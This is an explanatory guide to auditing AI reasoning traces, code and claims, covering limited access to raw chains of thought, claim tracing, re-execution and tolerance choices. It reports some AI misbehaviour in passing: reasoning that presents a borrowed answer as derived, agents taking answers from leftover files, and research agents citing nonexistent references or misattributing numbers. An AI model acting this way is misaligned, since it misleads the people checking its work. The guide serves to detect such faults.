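# Auditing AI reasoning through explicit steps and executable code: what can and cannot be checked

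## What the auditor is given, and the three questions to ask of it

Many of the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now work through a problem in text before they answer. Some also write and run code as they work, or produce a mathematical proof that a machine can check. Auditing AI reasoning means inspecting this material to judge how far to rely on the answer.

An artefact is any file that the auditor can inspect. Artefacts include the answer, the reasoning trace, code, data, reports, formal proofs and the run log. The reasoning trace, which most papers call "chain of thought", is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before or alongside its answer. The run log records what the system executed, including attempts that it later discarded. An auditor may have only two or three of these artefacts, which limits what the audit can check.

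### One problem, answered in prose and in code

A print shop charges a set-up fee of 45 euros, then 12 cents for each of the first 1,000 leaflets and 8 cents for each leaflet after that. A customer wants 2,600 leaflets and asks a model for the price. The model might reply in prose: the first 1,000 leaflets cost 120 euros, the other 1,600 cost 128 euros, and with the set-up fee the order comes to 293 euros. Or it might write a short program, working in cents, and run it:

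```
order = 2600
setup = 4500
first = 1000 * 12
rest  = (order - 1000) * 8
print(setup + first + rest)
```

The program prints 29300, the same 293 euros.

To check the prose, a reader has to redo the sums, which takes a minute here but could take weeks for a long statistical analysis. Anyone with Python installed can rerun the program and compare its output with the reported result. Each quantity in the program also has a name and one definition, so a reader can see that the 1,600 comes from a subtraction and that the fee is counted once.

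An outsider can also change the input. For an order of 900 leaflets, the program prints 15700, or 157 euros, but the price under the shop's rule is 153 euros. The program is wrong because it charges for 1,000 leaflets at the higher price and then subtracts 100 at the lower price. The prose answer may rest on the same faulty method, but an outsider can't check this by running it on a different order.

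Two papers from 2022 presented this technique as a way to get more accurate answers, not as a help to auditors. *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, observes that models often break a problem into the right steps but then make arithmetic mistakes. It therefore has the model write its intermediate steps as a program, which an interpreter runs to get the answer. On 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks, this gave more accurate results than much larger models achieved. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, tested the same approach on five collections of maths word problems and three of financial questions, and found an average gain of around 12% over reasoning in prose. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) finds that the two methods are similar and differ mainly in their prompts, which Chen and colleagues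 tailored to each benchmark. It also points to work from 2017 that had already broken word problems into steps.

In these methods, the model turns the problem into runnable steps and the interpreter does the arithmetic. The interpreter does not detect a condition that the model missed or a quantity that it misread, as with the order of 900 leaflets, so an auditor still has to look for these errors.

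### Three questions that look like one

An auditor can ask whether the result is right, whether the written steps support it, and whether those steps produced it. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

Suppose the prose reply had listed the first 1,000 leaflets at 130 euros and the other 1,600 at 118. The two errors cancel, so the total of 293 euros is still right, but the steps do not support it. Now suppose the model misreads the order as 2,060 leaflets and calculates correctly from there, arriving at 249.80 euros. Each step follows from the one before it, but the result is wrong because the customer ordered 2,600 leaflets.

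The question of what produced the answer is less obvious. Suppose the customer had added, "my colleague makes it 293". A model might adopt that figure and then write a tidy derivation that ends there. The result is right and the steps are sound, but the answer came from the colleague. This does no harm on this order, but on the next one the colleague may be wrong, and the model may write an equally tidy derivation of the wrong price. The question therefore matters much more to someone who plans to rely on the model again than to someone who needs only this one price. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how well written reasoning reflects what actually led the model to its answer. They have separate tests for it because reading the steps cannot establish it.

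If the auditor re-runs the code and the output matches the reported figure, the auditor knows that the program produces that figure, but not why the model wrote that program. For example, the one-line program `print(29300)` would pass this check without calculating anything.

The difference between right answers and right steps also matters when developers train models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared giving a model feedback on only its final answers with giving it feedback on its individual steps. The results suggest that feedback on answers is enough, and needs fewer human labels, if the only goal is a low rate of wrong answers. Getting the steps right required feedback on the steps themselves, or an approximation of it.

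The paper's rule of thumb is to judge by outcome where a reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists, and by process otherwise. This works fairly well for audits too. The derivation hardly matters if the customer can call the shop and ask for the price, but when nobody can confirm the result directly, the steps are most of the evidence. In teaching, the reader may want the steps themselves.

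### Matching the specification, and having the right one

A specification states what the code, analysis or proof was supposed to do. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether the work matches the specification, and "validation" to mean checking whether the specification was the right one.

In the leaflet case, the specification is the pricing rule and the customer's request. The program meets it for 2,600 leaflets. The wrong price for 900 leaflets is a fault only if the customer asked for a tool that prices any order, rather than a price for this one. An auditor without a written specification has to establish which the customer asked for before testing anything.

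Validation also checks whether the rule itself is right. Suppose the customer had copied the rule from a price list that read "12 cents each, over 1,000: 8 cents each". The shop may mean that a large order gets the lower price on every leaflet, in which case the bill is 253 euros. The program would match the rule as typed, but the customer would still have budgeted 40 euros too much. Someone has to ask the shop what it means, because rerunning the code will not reveal the mistake.

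There are also two kinds of check. In a deterministic check, a program gives the same verdict each time, and anyone can repeat it. Examples are comparing 29300 with the reported price and running a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. In a reader check, a human or a model reads an artefact and judges something no program can settle, such as whether the variables `first` and `rest` capture what the price list means. A reader check done by a model is still not deterministic, even if the model returns a clear "pass", because another model, or the same one on another day, may judge differently. Verification can use both kinds of check. Validation relies almost entirely on reader checks, because it compares a specification with what somebody wanted.

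A repeatable check can still miss faults. For example, re-running the leaflet program with its original input will never reveal the fault at 900 leaflets.

### How much a check catches

Two rates describe the performance of a check. Recall is the share of truly faulty items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags as faulty. Take an invented batch of 200 worked solutions, 40 of them faulty:

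| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

Recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the false-positive rate is 16 out of 160, or 10%. Both figures are needed, since a check that flags everything has perfect recall. Accuracy can't replace them, because a check that never flags anything would be correct on 80% of the 200 solutions, compared with 174, or 87%, for this check.

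The share of flags that point to a real fault depends on how common faults are. In this batch, 30 of the 46 flagged solutions are faulty, about 65%. In a batch of 1,000 solutions with only 20 faulty, the same check would flag 15 of the faulty ones and 98 sound ones, so only about 13% of its flags would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of faulty items, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that point to a real fault is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Among the solutions that pass the check, 6.5% are faulty in the first batch and about 0.6% in the second. An auditor who quotes a published recall figure should therefore also give an estimate of how many faults to expect, and should ask whether the faults in the published test resemble those in the work being audited.

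### What outsiders can see today

Customers of the large closed models do not get the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns it. A customer can request a summary written by a different model, but newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can continue from in the next turn but a reader cannot use.

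Access used to be wider. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking and that, in the rare cases where customers needed the full text from Claude 4 models, they could contact the sales team.

The other two big providers do much the same. According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written around GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives customers a summary of the hidden reasoning if they request one and reports how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) the reasoning used. Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini models' thoughts, and only on request, but charges for the full thoughts.

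There are exceptions. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought itself, in a field next to the answer. Raw traces are also available from the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out providing raw traces from the models on its own servers "for the time being".

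So the "reasoning" in an audit file is often a second model's summary of it. If a step is missing or wrong, the auditor cannot tell whether the model or the summariser is responsible. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary can do that and still leave out an error as small as a misplaced minus sign. An audit report should record whether the auditor had the raw trace, a summary or nothing. Not having the raw trace matters most for the question of what produced the answer. It matters less for questions about the result and whether the steps support it, because a customer can ask for the code, the data and a worked solution as part of the delivery.

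Outside evaluators sometimes get more. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, received raw chains of thought from the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves or silently withdraw from the exercise.

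METR (2026) worked under tighter terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the raw traces under a non-disclosure agreement, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and reports that it led to no changes in its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. In both cases, the public has to rely on METR's reading of the traces because it cannot see them.

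*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes raw traces as part of "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, in which an evaluator can query a model but cannot look inside it. Even so, evaluators only sometimes get raw traces, and they often have days rather than weeks to work. Two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

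The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that AI companies can sign, also covers reasoning traces. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists chains of thought among its examples of the access that signatories are to give independent evaluators. The code concerns evaluations of whole models rather than audits of single answers, but its requirements are similar. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which an auditor needs for re-execution. It also lists, as one mark of a sound evaluation, the use of reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'". A company can provide readable traces by handing over the text, but even the full text does not settle what produced the answer, so an evaluator who has it may still not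 know whether it is representative.

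## Breaking the output into claims and choosing a check for each

Before judging the work, the auditor settles which versions of the code, data and environment to audit and lists the claims in the output. For each claim, the auditor names the evidence and decides who or what will check it. Most of this is clerical, but an auditor who skips it may spend a day testing a program that did not produce the result.

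### Fixing the versions

An AI system can revise its code dozens of times in an afternoon, so the code in the audit file may not be the code that produced the reported figure. The auditor therefore records a hash for each code or data file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A commit identifier does the same for a whole folder kept in Git, the standard version-control program. The auditor also records the versions of the programming language and its libraries, and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's "random" choices. *CrossAudit* (2026), a protocol for supervising AI research agents, builds this record-keeping into the work. It keeps the history in Git, gives each of the auditor's rules a permanent identifier, and runs scripts before any model reads anything.

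Matching hashes show that two copies of a file are identical, but not that anyone ran either copy. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that certain results came from a particular version of a memory system for language models. The source files and their hashes matched, but nothing tied the recorded runs to the code and libraries in use at the time, so the reviewers classed the claim as unverifiable. In another case, they recovered the run manifests, which record what a system executed, and could match each result to its code. The auditor should therefore ask for a log that was written at the time of the run and contains the code's hash.

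### Listing the claims

Suppose the print shop gives a model its order records, and the model reports: "Following the introduction of the bulk discount, the average order rose from 214 euros in 2024 to 231 euros in 2025, an increase of 7.9%, as studies of volume pricing would predict."

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in research papers into four types, each with its own kind of evidence, and the types fit this sentence well. The three figures are numerical claims, which must trace back to a recorded output. The remark about studies is a citation claim, which requires that the studies exist and say what the report attributes to them. The suggestion that the discount raised the average is a conclusion claim, which must follow from the other claims by reasoning that someone can check. The fourth type, the methodological claim, must match the code. The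 phrase "the average order" implies at least two such claims, one about whether cancelled orders are counted and one about whether the average is a mean or a median.

The list should keep the original wording, including any conditions and comparisons, because "orders rose in 2025" and "orders rose after the discount" need different evidence. Wang and colleagues follow this rule when they extract claims. They also merge statements of the same conclusion and leave out plans, hypotheses and withdrawn claims.

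A long report can yield hundreds of entries. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) argues that the main effort in checking such a report is tracing claims to their sources rather than reading it, and proposes measuring this effort as one part of a report's auditability. When time is short, the auditor can start with the claims that the reader's decision depends on. For the shop, that is probably the claim about the discount's effect.

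### Choosing a check

Each claim depends on one or more of nine properties, and no single kind of check works for all nine. Some properties need to be checked by a domain expert, meaning someone trained in the output's subject rather than in AI or software.

| Property | Who or what can settle it | What remains after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | A program, by re-execution in the recorded environment | The code may calculate the wrong thing |
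| The number comes from the run | A program, if the report names the run and the file; otherwise a reader who traces the number | The run may contain an error, or may be the best of many |
| The code meets the specification | Tests, for the cases they cover; a reader for the rest | Untested inputs, and mistakes in the specification |
| A proof step is valid | A proof assistant if the proof is formal; a mathematically trained reader if it is in prose | After a formal check, whether the theorem is the one people wanted; after a reading, also errors the reader missed |
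| The formal statement matches the claim (statement fidelity) | A reader who knows both the formal language and the subject | A definition that differs subtly from the usual one |
| The data mean what their labels say | Someone who knows how the data came about; a program can check only formats, units and ranges | Wrong values that look plausible |
| The assumptions suit the case | A domain expert | Assumptions nobody wrote down, and disagreement between experts |
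| The result is new | A domain expert with a literature search | Earlier work that the search missed |
| The trace is faithful | Nobody, from the text alone; experiments that change the input can give evidence | Influences that the experiments did not test |

The figure of 231 euros depends on four of these properties. The code has to run, the figure has to come from that run, the code has to calculate the average the shop asked for, and the labels in the order records have to be accurate. A program can check the first two. Someone at the shop has to check the last by confirming whether the column headed "total" includes tax. The conclusion about the discount also assumes that nothing else pushed orders up in 2025, such as a rise in the price of paper.

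The checks on the program usually come first because they take little effort. There is little point in asking the owner about a column if the script doesn't print 231.

Meng and colleagues divided the work in a similar way when they audited 75 papers written by five AI research systems, one of them their own. A program reran each submitted solution and compared its score with the one in the paper. Another program looked up each reference in scholarly databases, and a model resolved near matches. Models voted on whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether the method section described the code. The majority vote reduces noise, but it is still a reader check, and even the score comparison relied on a model to extract the reported score from the paper. In the worst system for each check, 21% of references matched no real publication, only 42% of papers passed the score check, and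 only 20% described their code accurately. Their own system did best, which is less impressive because they designed both the system and the audit around the same standard. Their four types cover only claims that current tools can check, and they leave qualitative observations and theoretical properties to expertise or subjective judgement.

### The model names its evidence, and code verifies it

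Finding the source of a number among thousands of files is hard, but confirming the source is easy once somebody has named it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) turns this into a rule for scientific work: "the model names its evidence, and code verifies it." In the shop's report, the model would attach a note to the figure of 231 euros that names the results file, its exact version and the line `"mean_2025": 231.04`. A program then opens that version of the file, looks for the quoted line and compares the numbers. The auditor doesn't have to trust the model's note, because the check fails if the line is missing or the numbers don't match.

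Dong's system applies the rule to more than numbers. Quantities must have the units that the file format prescribes, every input that a result depends on must exist, and a calculation reported as converged must meet its own convergence threshold. The system labels a finding "verified" if code produced it and "raised" if it comes only from a model's reading. A failed program check blocks the work regardless of the model's output. A serious objection from the model alone either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on the project's settings. The same two labels are useful to an auditor working by hand.

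The check does not detect errors in the source itself. In Dong's tests, it flagged all 49 reports that did not match their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in every file.

It can also fail if the note points to the wrong source. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether the number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. The note therefore has to identify the run and quantity the number belongs to, and someone has to compare them with the sentence in the report. If 231 is the average for December, the claim is wrong even though the quoted line is real.

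A number that a program can't trace isn't necessarily false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a stricter program that uses the surrounding text, and human annotators could trace more than half of the numbers it did not certify.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

Numbers are easier to check than other claims. Wang and colleagues also audit what a report says about its sources, its method and the meaning of its results. They built a research system called XCIENTIST and compared its records with those of three other systems on three tasks: memory for language models, traffic forecasting and neural networks that solve physics equations.

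The audit checks up to three links for each claim. The first link, from the literature to the idea, holds if the cited source contains what the report attributes to it, under the same conditions. The second, from idea to implementation, holds if the method that the report credits is the one that ran. The design of an early XCIENTIST run on traffic forecasts broke this link. The task was to add a correction to an existing model, but the code replaced the model. The third link, from experiment to claim, breaks if the conclusion goes further than the tests did, for example by crediting one component with a gain that was measured only for the whole system.

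The procedure combines model judgement with program checks. A model extracts the claims and decides which links the wording of each one requires. A keyword search and the report's file references then supply candidate evidence. The model judges each link and must quote the passages it relies on. Programs confirm that the quoted passages exist and reject support that consists only of repetition within the report. For a claim about the method, they require evidence that the code ran, not just that it exists. They also recalculate figures from the retrieved values. The model still judges whether a passage supports a claim.

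A claim counts as supported if every necessary link holds, and as "drifted" if at least one is demonstrably broken. If no link is demonstrably broken but evidence is missing, the claim is unverifiable. The headline rate adds the last two groups together:

audit claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims that need the link

This makes the rate easy to misread. One comparison system had a rate of 100% on implementation claims in the memory task because all 16 were unverifiable, though none was a confirmed mismatch. XCIENTIST's rates ran from 3.6% to 16.7%, against 10% to 100% for the others. Across all tasks and links, XCIENTIST had 3 drifted and 26 unverifiable records out of 362, while the other systems together had 14 and 172 out of 344. Most of the difference therefore comes from record-keeping. XCIENTIST's developers designed its records for this kind of tracing and ran the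 audit themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system makes fewer mistakes.

Wang and colleagues had a model with web access look for more evidence on the 198 unverifiable records. It found that 135 were supported, 35 had drifted and 28 were still unresolved. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an unverifiable claim is either sound or unsound.

Individual cases show why checking the numbers alone is not enough. One report stated that a training adjustment slightly helped on a one-dimensional heat problem and did harm on two others. The records showed the reverse. On one of the other two problems, the error was 1.00 with the adjustment and 1.57 without it. The report had swapped the two conditions, but searching the files for its numbers would not have revealed the mistake, because they were all there. Another report said an adjustment made training more stable, but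 the files held only final errors and records of training progress, with no definition or comparison of stability. The same "drifted" label also went to a report that gave the top of a range as 1.75% where the recalculated value rounds to 1.76%. The claim list therefore needs a note on how much each mismatch matters.

### Recovering the specification from the code

Some claims are missing from the list because they were never written down. A model that turns a request into code has to settle every detail the request left open, and it rarely records these choices in the program. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) tries to make such choices explicit in particle physics.

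The user starts with a task card, an itemised list of the selection rules, quantities and plots that the analysis should contain. After one model writes the program, a "tracer" goes through the card and describes what the code does for each item, with line numbers and the chain of definitions behind every quantity. This produces a second specification, based on the code. A "critique" stage compares it with the card and reports mismatches, extra steps and ambiguous phrases.

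One card contained the line "Veto events with b-tagged jets". A jet is a spray of particles from a collision, and a b-tag marks it as probably coming from a bottom quark. The program has to discard collisions, or "events", that contain such a jet. The analysis also selects jets by momentum and angle, and the line does not say whether the veto applies to the selected jets or to all of them. Reduced to their essentials, the two possible programs are:

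```
# Program A: only selected jets count
selected = [j for j in jets if j.pt > 30 and abs(j.eta) < 4.7]
keep = not any(j.btag for j in selected)

# Program B: every jet counts
keep = not any(j.btag for j in jets)
```

Here `pt` is the jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam and `eta` describes its angle to the beam. Suppose an event has two untagged jets with `pt` of 80 and 60, and a tagged jet with `pt` of 22. Program A ignores the weak jet and keeps the event, but program B discards the event. Both programs run without error and are consistent with the line as written. In Hammad and Nojiri's tests, one model wrote the first version and another wrote the second. Testing can't show which is correct until a physicist says which one the analysis needs. The revised card adds "among the selected jets".

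The critique flagged the ambiguity in that case, but it missed a more damaging one in another card. That card gave 100–250 GeV as the range of a plot, and nine of ten generated programs also discarded every event outside that range. They ended with 1,205 events, while the tenth program, which did not apply the cut, kept 1,777. Neither the tracer nor the critique caught the unrequested cut in any of the nine. Relying on agreement between programs would have misled an auditor, because only the tenth had followed the card on this point.

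A clearer card removed the errors it targeted, though it removed the plot-range error by making the cut an official requirement. The smaller model then made new mistakes, including a wrong angle threshold for one type of particle in all ten runs.

The recovered specification can be wrong. In all ten runs of one analysis, the tracer described combined objects that the code never defined. It was given the card along with the code, which may have led it to find what the card specified. An auditor working by hand may do better to describe the code before rereading the request. Asking a model to find the ambiguities in advance also produces many unnecessary questions. Of the 208 that one version raised, 47 concerned choices that were really open, and 143 concerned points already settled in the card. These models were small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better, but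 the line numbers are still worth following.

### What public releases leave uncheckable

Auditors outside the developer's team often lack the files that these steps call for. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 runnable AI research systems, of which 20 (83%) release their code. Only 9 (38%) release random seeds or run logs, which the survey calls execution traces, and the share that releases both may be lower. The sample is small, one person did the main coding of the systems, and nobody tested whether the released code runs.

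For the other 15 systems, an auditor can't confirm from the public record that the reported number came from the run. An auditor who has the code can rerun it, but a different result could be due to a different seed or a false report. The auditor can still test whether the code meets the specification, but without a log can't confirm that this version produced the published result. The auditor also can't check whether the trace is faithful unless the developer has released the model's reasoning, which an execution log may not include.

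Developers report any check that results are new for only 9 of the 24 systems, but a domain expert can search the literature without the developers' files. Selection among several runs needs a separate check. For 16 systems, the developers explain how they chose the result they report, but an outsider needs the discarded runs to confirm it.

Where a file is missing, the auditor enters "unverifiable" next to the claim, names the file and asks the developer for it.

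## Running the code again and tracing the numbers

Once the claims are listed and the file versions fixed, the auditor can start the checks that a program can settle. Re-execution means running the supplied code again and comparing its output with the reported result. Tracing means following each reported number to the line of output it came from. An audit needs both, because a script can run correctly and print a number that the report labels as the wrong quantity.

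### A rerun, step by step

The auditor first installs the recorded versions of the programming language and its libraries on a clean machine or in a container, which is an isolated software environment that holds only what the auditor puts in it. Code that runs only on the developer's computer may depend on a file or setting that the auditor did not receive.

Next, the auditor moves the old output files to another folder. Otherwise, if the script crashes halfway, old results may remain where the new ones should be. An AI agent doing the rerun can also take its answer from an old file. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of agents working on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks that each require an agent to reproduce a result from a paper's code and data. In 20 of the tasks, the agent could get the answer with little or no work from material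 that was there before the run.

The auditor then sets the recorded seed and runs the whole chain from the raw data. Starting from a saved intermediate table is quicker, but it skips the cleaning stage and carries over any mistake made there.

If the code crashes, the auditor changes only what stops it from running, such as a file path or a library version, and keeps a list of the changes. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents that made a targeted fix got the right answer 95% of the time, against 68% for agents that gave up on the original code and rewrote it. The gap was the same on the 26 tasks that had both fixes and rewrites, which suggests it didn't arise because agents rewrote more often on harder tasks. An auditor also has another reason to avoid rewriting, because the new program isn't the one that produced the reported result.

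The last step is to compare the output with the report, using a tolerance chosen beforehand. An auditor who picks the tolerance after seeing the difference can make almost any result pass.

### From the output to the sentence

Suppose the print shop's script, run again, gives average orders of 213.87 euros for 2024 and 231.04 euros for 2025. These match the 214 and 231 in the report. The report also claims an increase of 7.9%, which doesn't appear in the output, so the auditor has to recalculate it. The unrounded averages give 8.0%, while the rounded ones give 7.9%, so the model evidently rounded before dividing. This does no harm here, but it belongs in the audit notes because rounding first would hide a rise from 213.6 to 214.4, since both round to 214.

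Sometimes several numbers in the output fit the sentence. In one CORE-Bench task, the paper's code yields three different p-values for the same comparison, and Nadgir and colleagues had to accept all three as correct. In another, GPT-5.4 calculated all four scores of a drug-sensitivity benchmark and then reported the wrong one. If it is at all unclear which quantity a label in the output refers to, the auditor reads the code that wrote the label.

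### Why honest reruns differ

A rerun that gives a different number doesn't show that the original was made up. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but which of them a step gets depends on what ran before it. One social science script in CORE-Bench sets its seed on an early line. An agent that reruns only the later bootstrap step, which resamples the data many times to estimate uncertainty, gets different samples and so a different p-value.

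Library versions can also change the answer. Another task is to read a value off a curve, and the answer under Python 3.12 with newer libraries differs from the one under Python 3.6, the version used in the paper.

Hardware can change results because computers round after every operation, which makes the last digits of a sum depend on the order of addition. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum between many small units, and the order in which it combines their totals may vary. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow over a long calculation such as training a neural network.

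Two or three matching reruns don't rule out randomness. CORE-Bench ran one paper's code three times and got the same answer each time. After several agents had "failed" the task without any visible mistake, the benchmark's maintainers ran the script twice more and found that the answer changes between runs.

Calls to a language model are the hardest part of a run to reproduce. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a study of mismatches between papers and their code, used an open model as a judge with a fixed seed, but the verdicts still varied slightly between runs. A company can also change or withdraw a model it hosts. The software around the model affects results too. GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, than with a later one. The auditor should ask for the saved model responses and first rerun the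 rest of the code on those, which should reproduce the result. New calls to the model then show how much the result depends on the particular responses the developer got.

### Choosing the tolerance

Counts and labels from the rerun should match the reported ones exactly. For a calculation without randomness, the result should equal the reported figure when rounded to the same number of digits. For example, a result of 231.04 matches a reported 231.

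When two files both hold unrounded values, auditors often use a ready-made comparison such as `np.allclose` from NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work. By default it accepts two values *a* and *b* if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |*b*|

The second term allows a relative difference of one part in 100,000. The first is an absolute allowance, needed because the relative one shrinks to nothing as *b* approaches zero. When the true result is very small, the absolute allowance can hide a large relative error. If the code gives 3 × 10⁻¹² and the reported value is 3 × 10⁻⁹, the reported value is a thousand times too large, but the comparison passes because the two differ by less than 10⁻⁸. For small quantities, the auditor has to set the absolute allowance well below the smallest difference that would matter.

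If the result depends on chance, one rerun isn't enough to set a tolerance. Nadgir and colleagues use a 95% prediction interval, which is the range in which one more run should fall 95% of the time if the results follow a bell curve. For *n* reruns with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, it is

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* comes from a standard statistical table and depends on *n*. Suppose the shop also has a sales forecast that starts from random values, and three reruns with different seeds predict an average order of 230.1, 231.0 and 232.2 euros. The interval runs from 225.9 to 236.3. A report of 238 fails, but a report of 227 passes, although no rerun came below 230. With three reruns, the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean, and with ten only about 2.4, so extra reruns make the test a good deal stricter.

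The reported value should be compared with this interval. The written instructions in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment call for checking whether the reproduced value falls inside it. Taken literally, that test always passes, because the interval is built around the reproduced values.

### Planted errors in results

Dong tested tracing, re-execution and an AI reader on the same set of errors. The study used CrossAudit, in which one company's model writes the work and another company's model audits it, given the findings of the program checks. Each approved piece of work comes with a receipt that links the verdict to the exact versions of the files and rules, so an outsider can confirm which version passed.

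Dong started with 74 programs that had passed the tests in SciCode, a collection of research programming problems. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a script to run it, a run log, a results file and a one-paragraph report with notes giving the source of its numbers. Each package had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions, the error made the files disagree. The report might have a wrong sign, two swapped digits or a value from a different test case, or a number might be off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000. In the other 25, Dong put the same wrong number in the log, the results file and the report, but did not change the program.

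The provenance checks, which compare each number with the source named in its note, caught all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors. They flagged no clean package.

One of the programs calculates a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The correct answer for the given inputs is 1, but every file in the faulty package had 1000. The provenance checks followed the note from the report to the results file and then to the log, found 1000 in each, and passed the package. The AI reader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, worked out the divergence from the code and the inputs, got 1, and flagged the package.

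Over four readings, it flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors. Its finding was sound in 21 of them, and in the other two it miscalculated and was right by luck. It also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Eight of these flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a report that listed a file as the source of the program's inputs when they were written into the program call. Of the other four flags, three rested on wrong calculations and one on a syntax error that didn't exist.

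Rerunning the code caught 70 of the 74 errors. The other four involved outputs so close to zero that the wrong value fell within the default tolerance of `np.allclose`.

So re-execution exposed nearly all the consistent errors that the provenance checks had passed. This worked only because the program was sound and the wrong numbers had gone into the files afterwards. If the program had contained the mistake, the rerun would have printed 1000 too. Dong tested AI readers separately on faulty programs, and they did worse on those.

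The provenance checks are worth running on everything because they take seconds and raised no false alarms in this study, but they don't replace the rerun. An AI reader is most useful when a rerun would take too long or need equipment the auditor doesn't have, provided that someone repeats the AI's calculation before acting on anything it flags.

### Planted errors in data

A rerun uses whatever data file it is given, so the data need a separate check. Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows each from four public tables on concrete strength, aerofoil noise, power-plant output and superconductors. Each sample came with a card giving every column's meaning and unit. Dong left 140 samples clean and put each of seven faults into 20 of the others.

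Before making the samples, Dong wrote a validator, a program that tests a file against fixed rules taken from the documentation. It checked for values outside the stated range, negative values where they make no sense, duplicate rows, the number −999 (a common placeholder for missing data) and whole numbers in columns that should have decimals. It flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and no clean ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, again with four readings, flagged 65 faulty samples and 4 clean ones. Between them, the two flagged 112 of the faulty samples.

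The validator caught all the negated values, duplicated rows, placeholders and rounded columns, which it was written to detect. It caught only 12 of the 40 samples with mixed units or swapped columns, because most of the altered values still looked possible. It caught none of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled some rows' values in the target column, the one an analysis would try to predict. Each shuffled value is plausible by itself but is in the wrong row.

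The AI reader flagged no shuffled columns or duplicated rows, and did worse than the validator on every fault the validator was written to find. It was stronger on the other two faults, mixed units and swapped columns, where it correctly identified 18 samples that the validator had passed. In one superconductor table, a material had an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres, while the radii of its three atoms differed by up to 135 picometres. The reader concluded that the average was impossible, and Dong had indeed converted that cell to ångströms.

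Of the 28 faulty samples that both missed, 20 were the shuffled tables. The surest way to find such a fault is to compare the file with the original source, row by row or by hash, if the auditor can get the original.

The choice of reader made a large difference. Dong also gave the samples to Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that had written the programs in the results study, and it flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones. In at least 48 of these, it claimed something that the file plainly contradicted, such as a missing column or a wrong number of rows, which a program should count instead.

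Both studies are small and come from a single independent researcher, who planted all the faults. The packages and tables were short enough for a model to read in full, so the reader's results may not carry over to a real project with thousands of files. An AI agent designed the studies, ran them and wrote them up under Dong's direction. Models also made every judgement about whether a finding was sound, and nobody had planned those counts in advance. Dong has not yet released the records, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. The finding that provenance checks pass consistent errors is still well supported, because it follows from how the checks work, but the result of 23 out of 25 is much less certain.

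### How well agents reproduce published work

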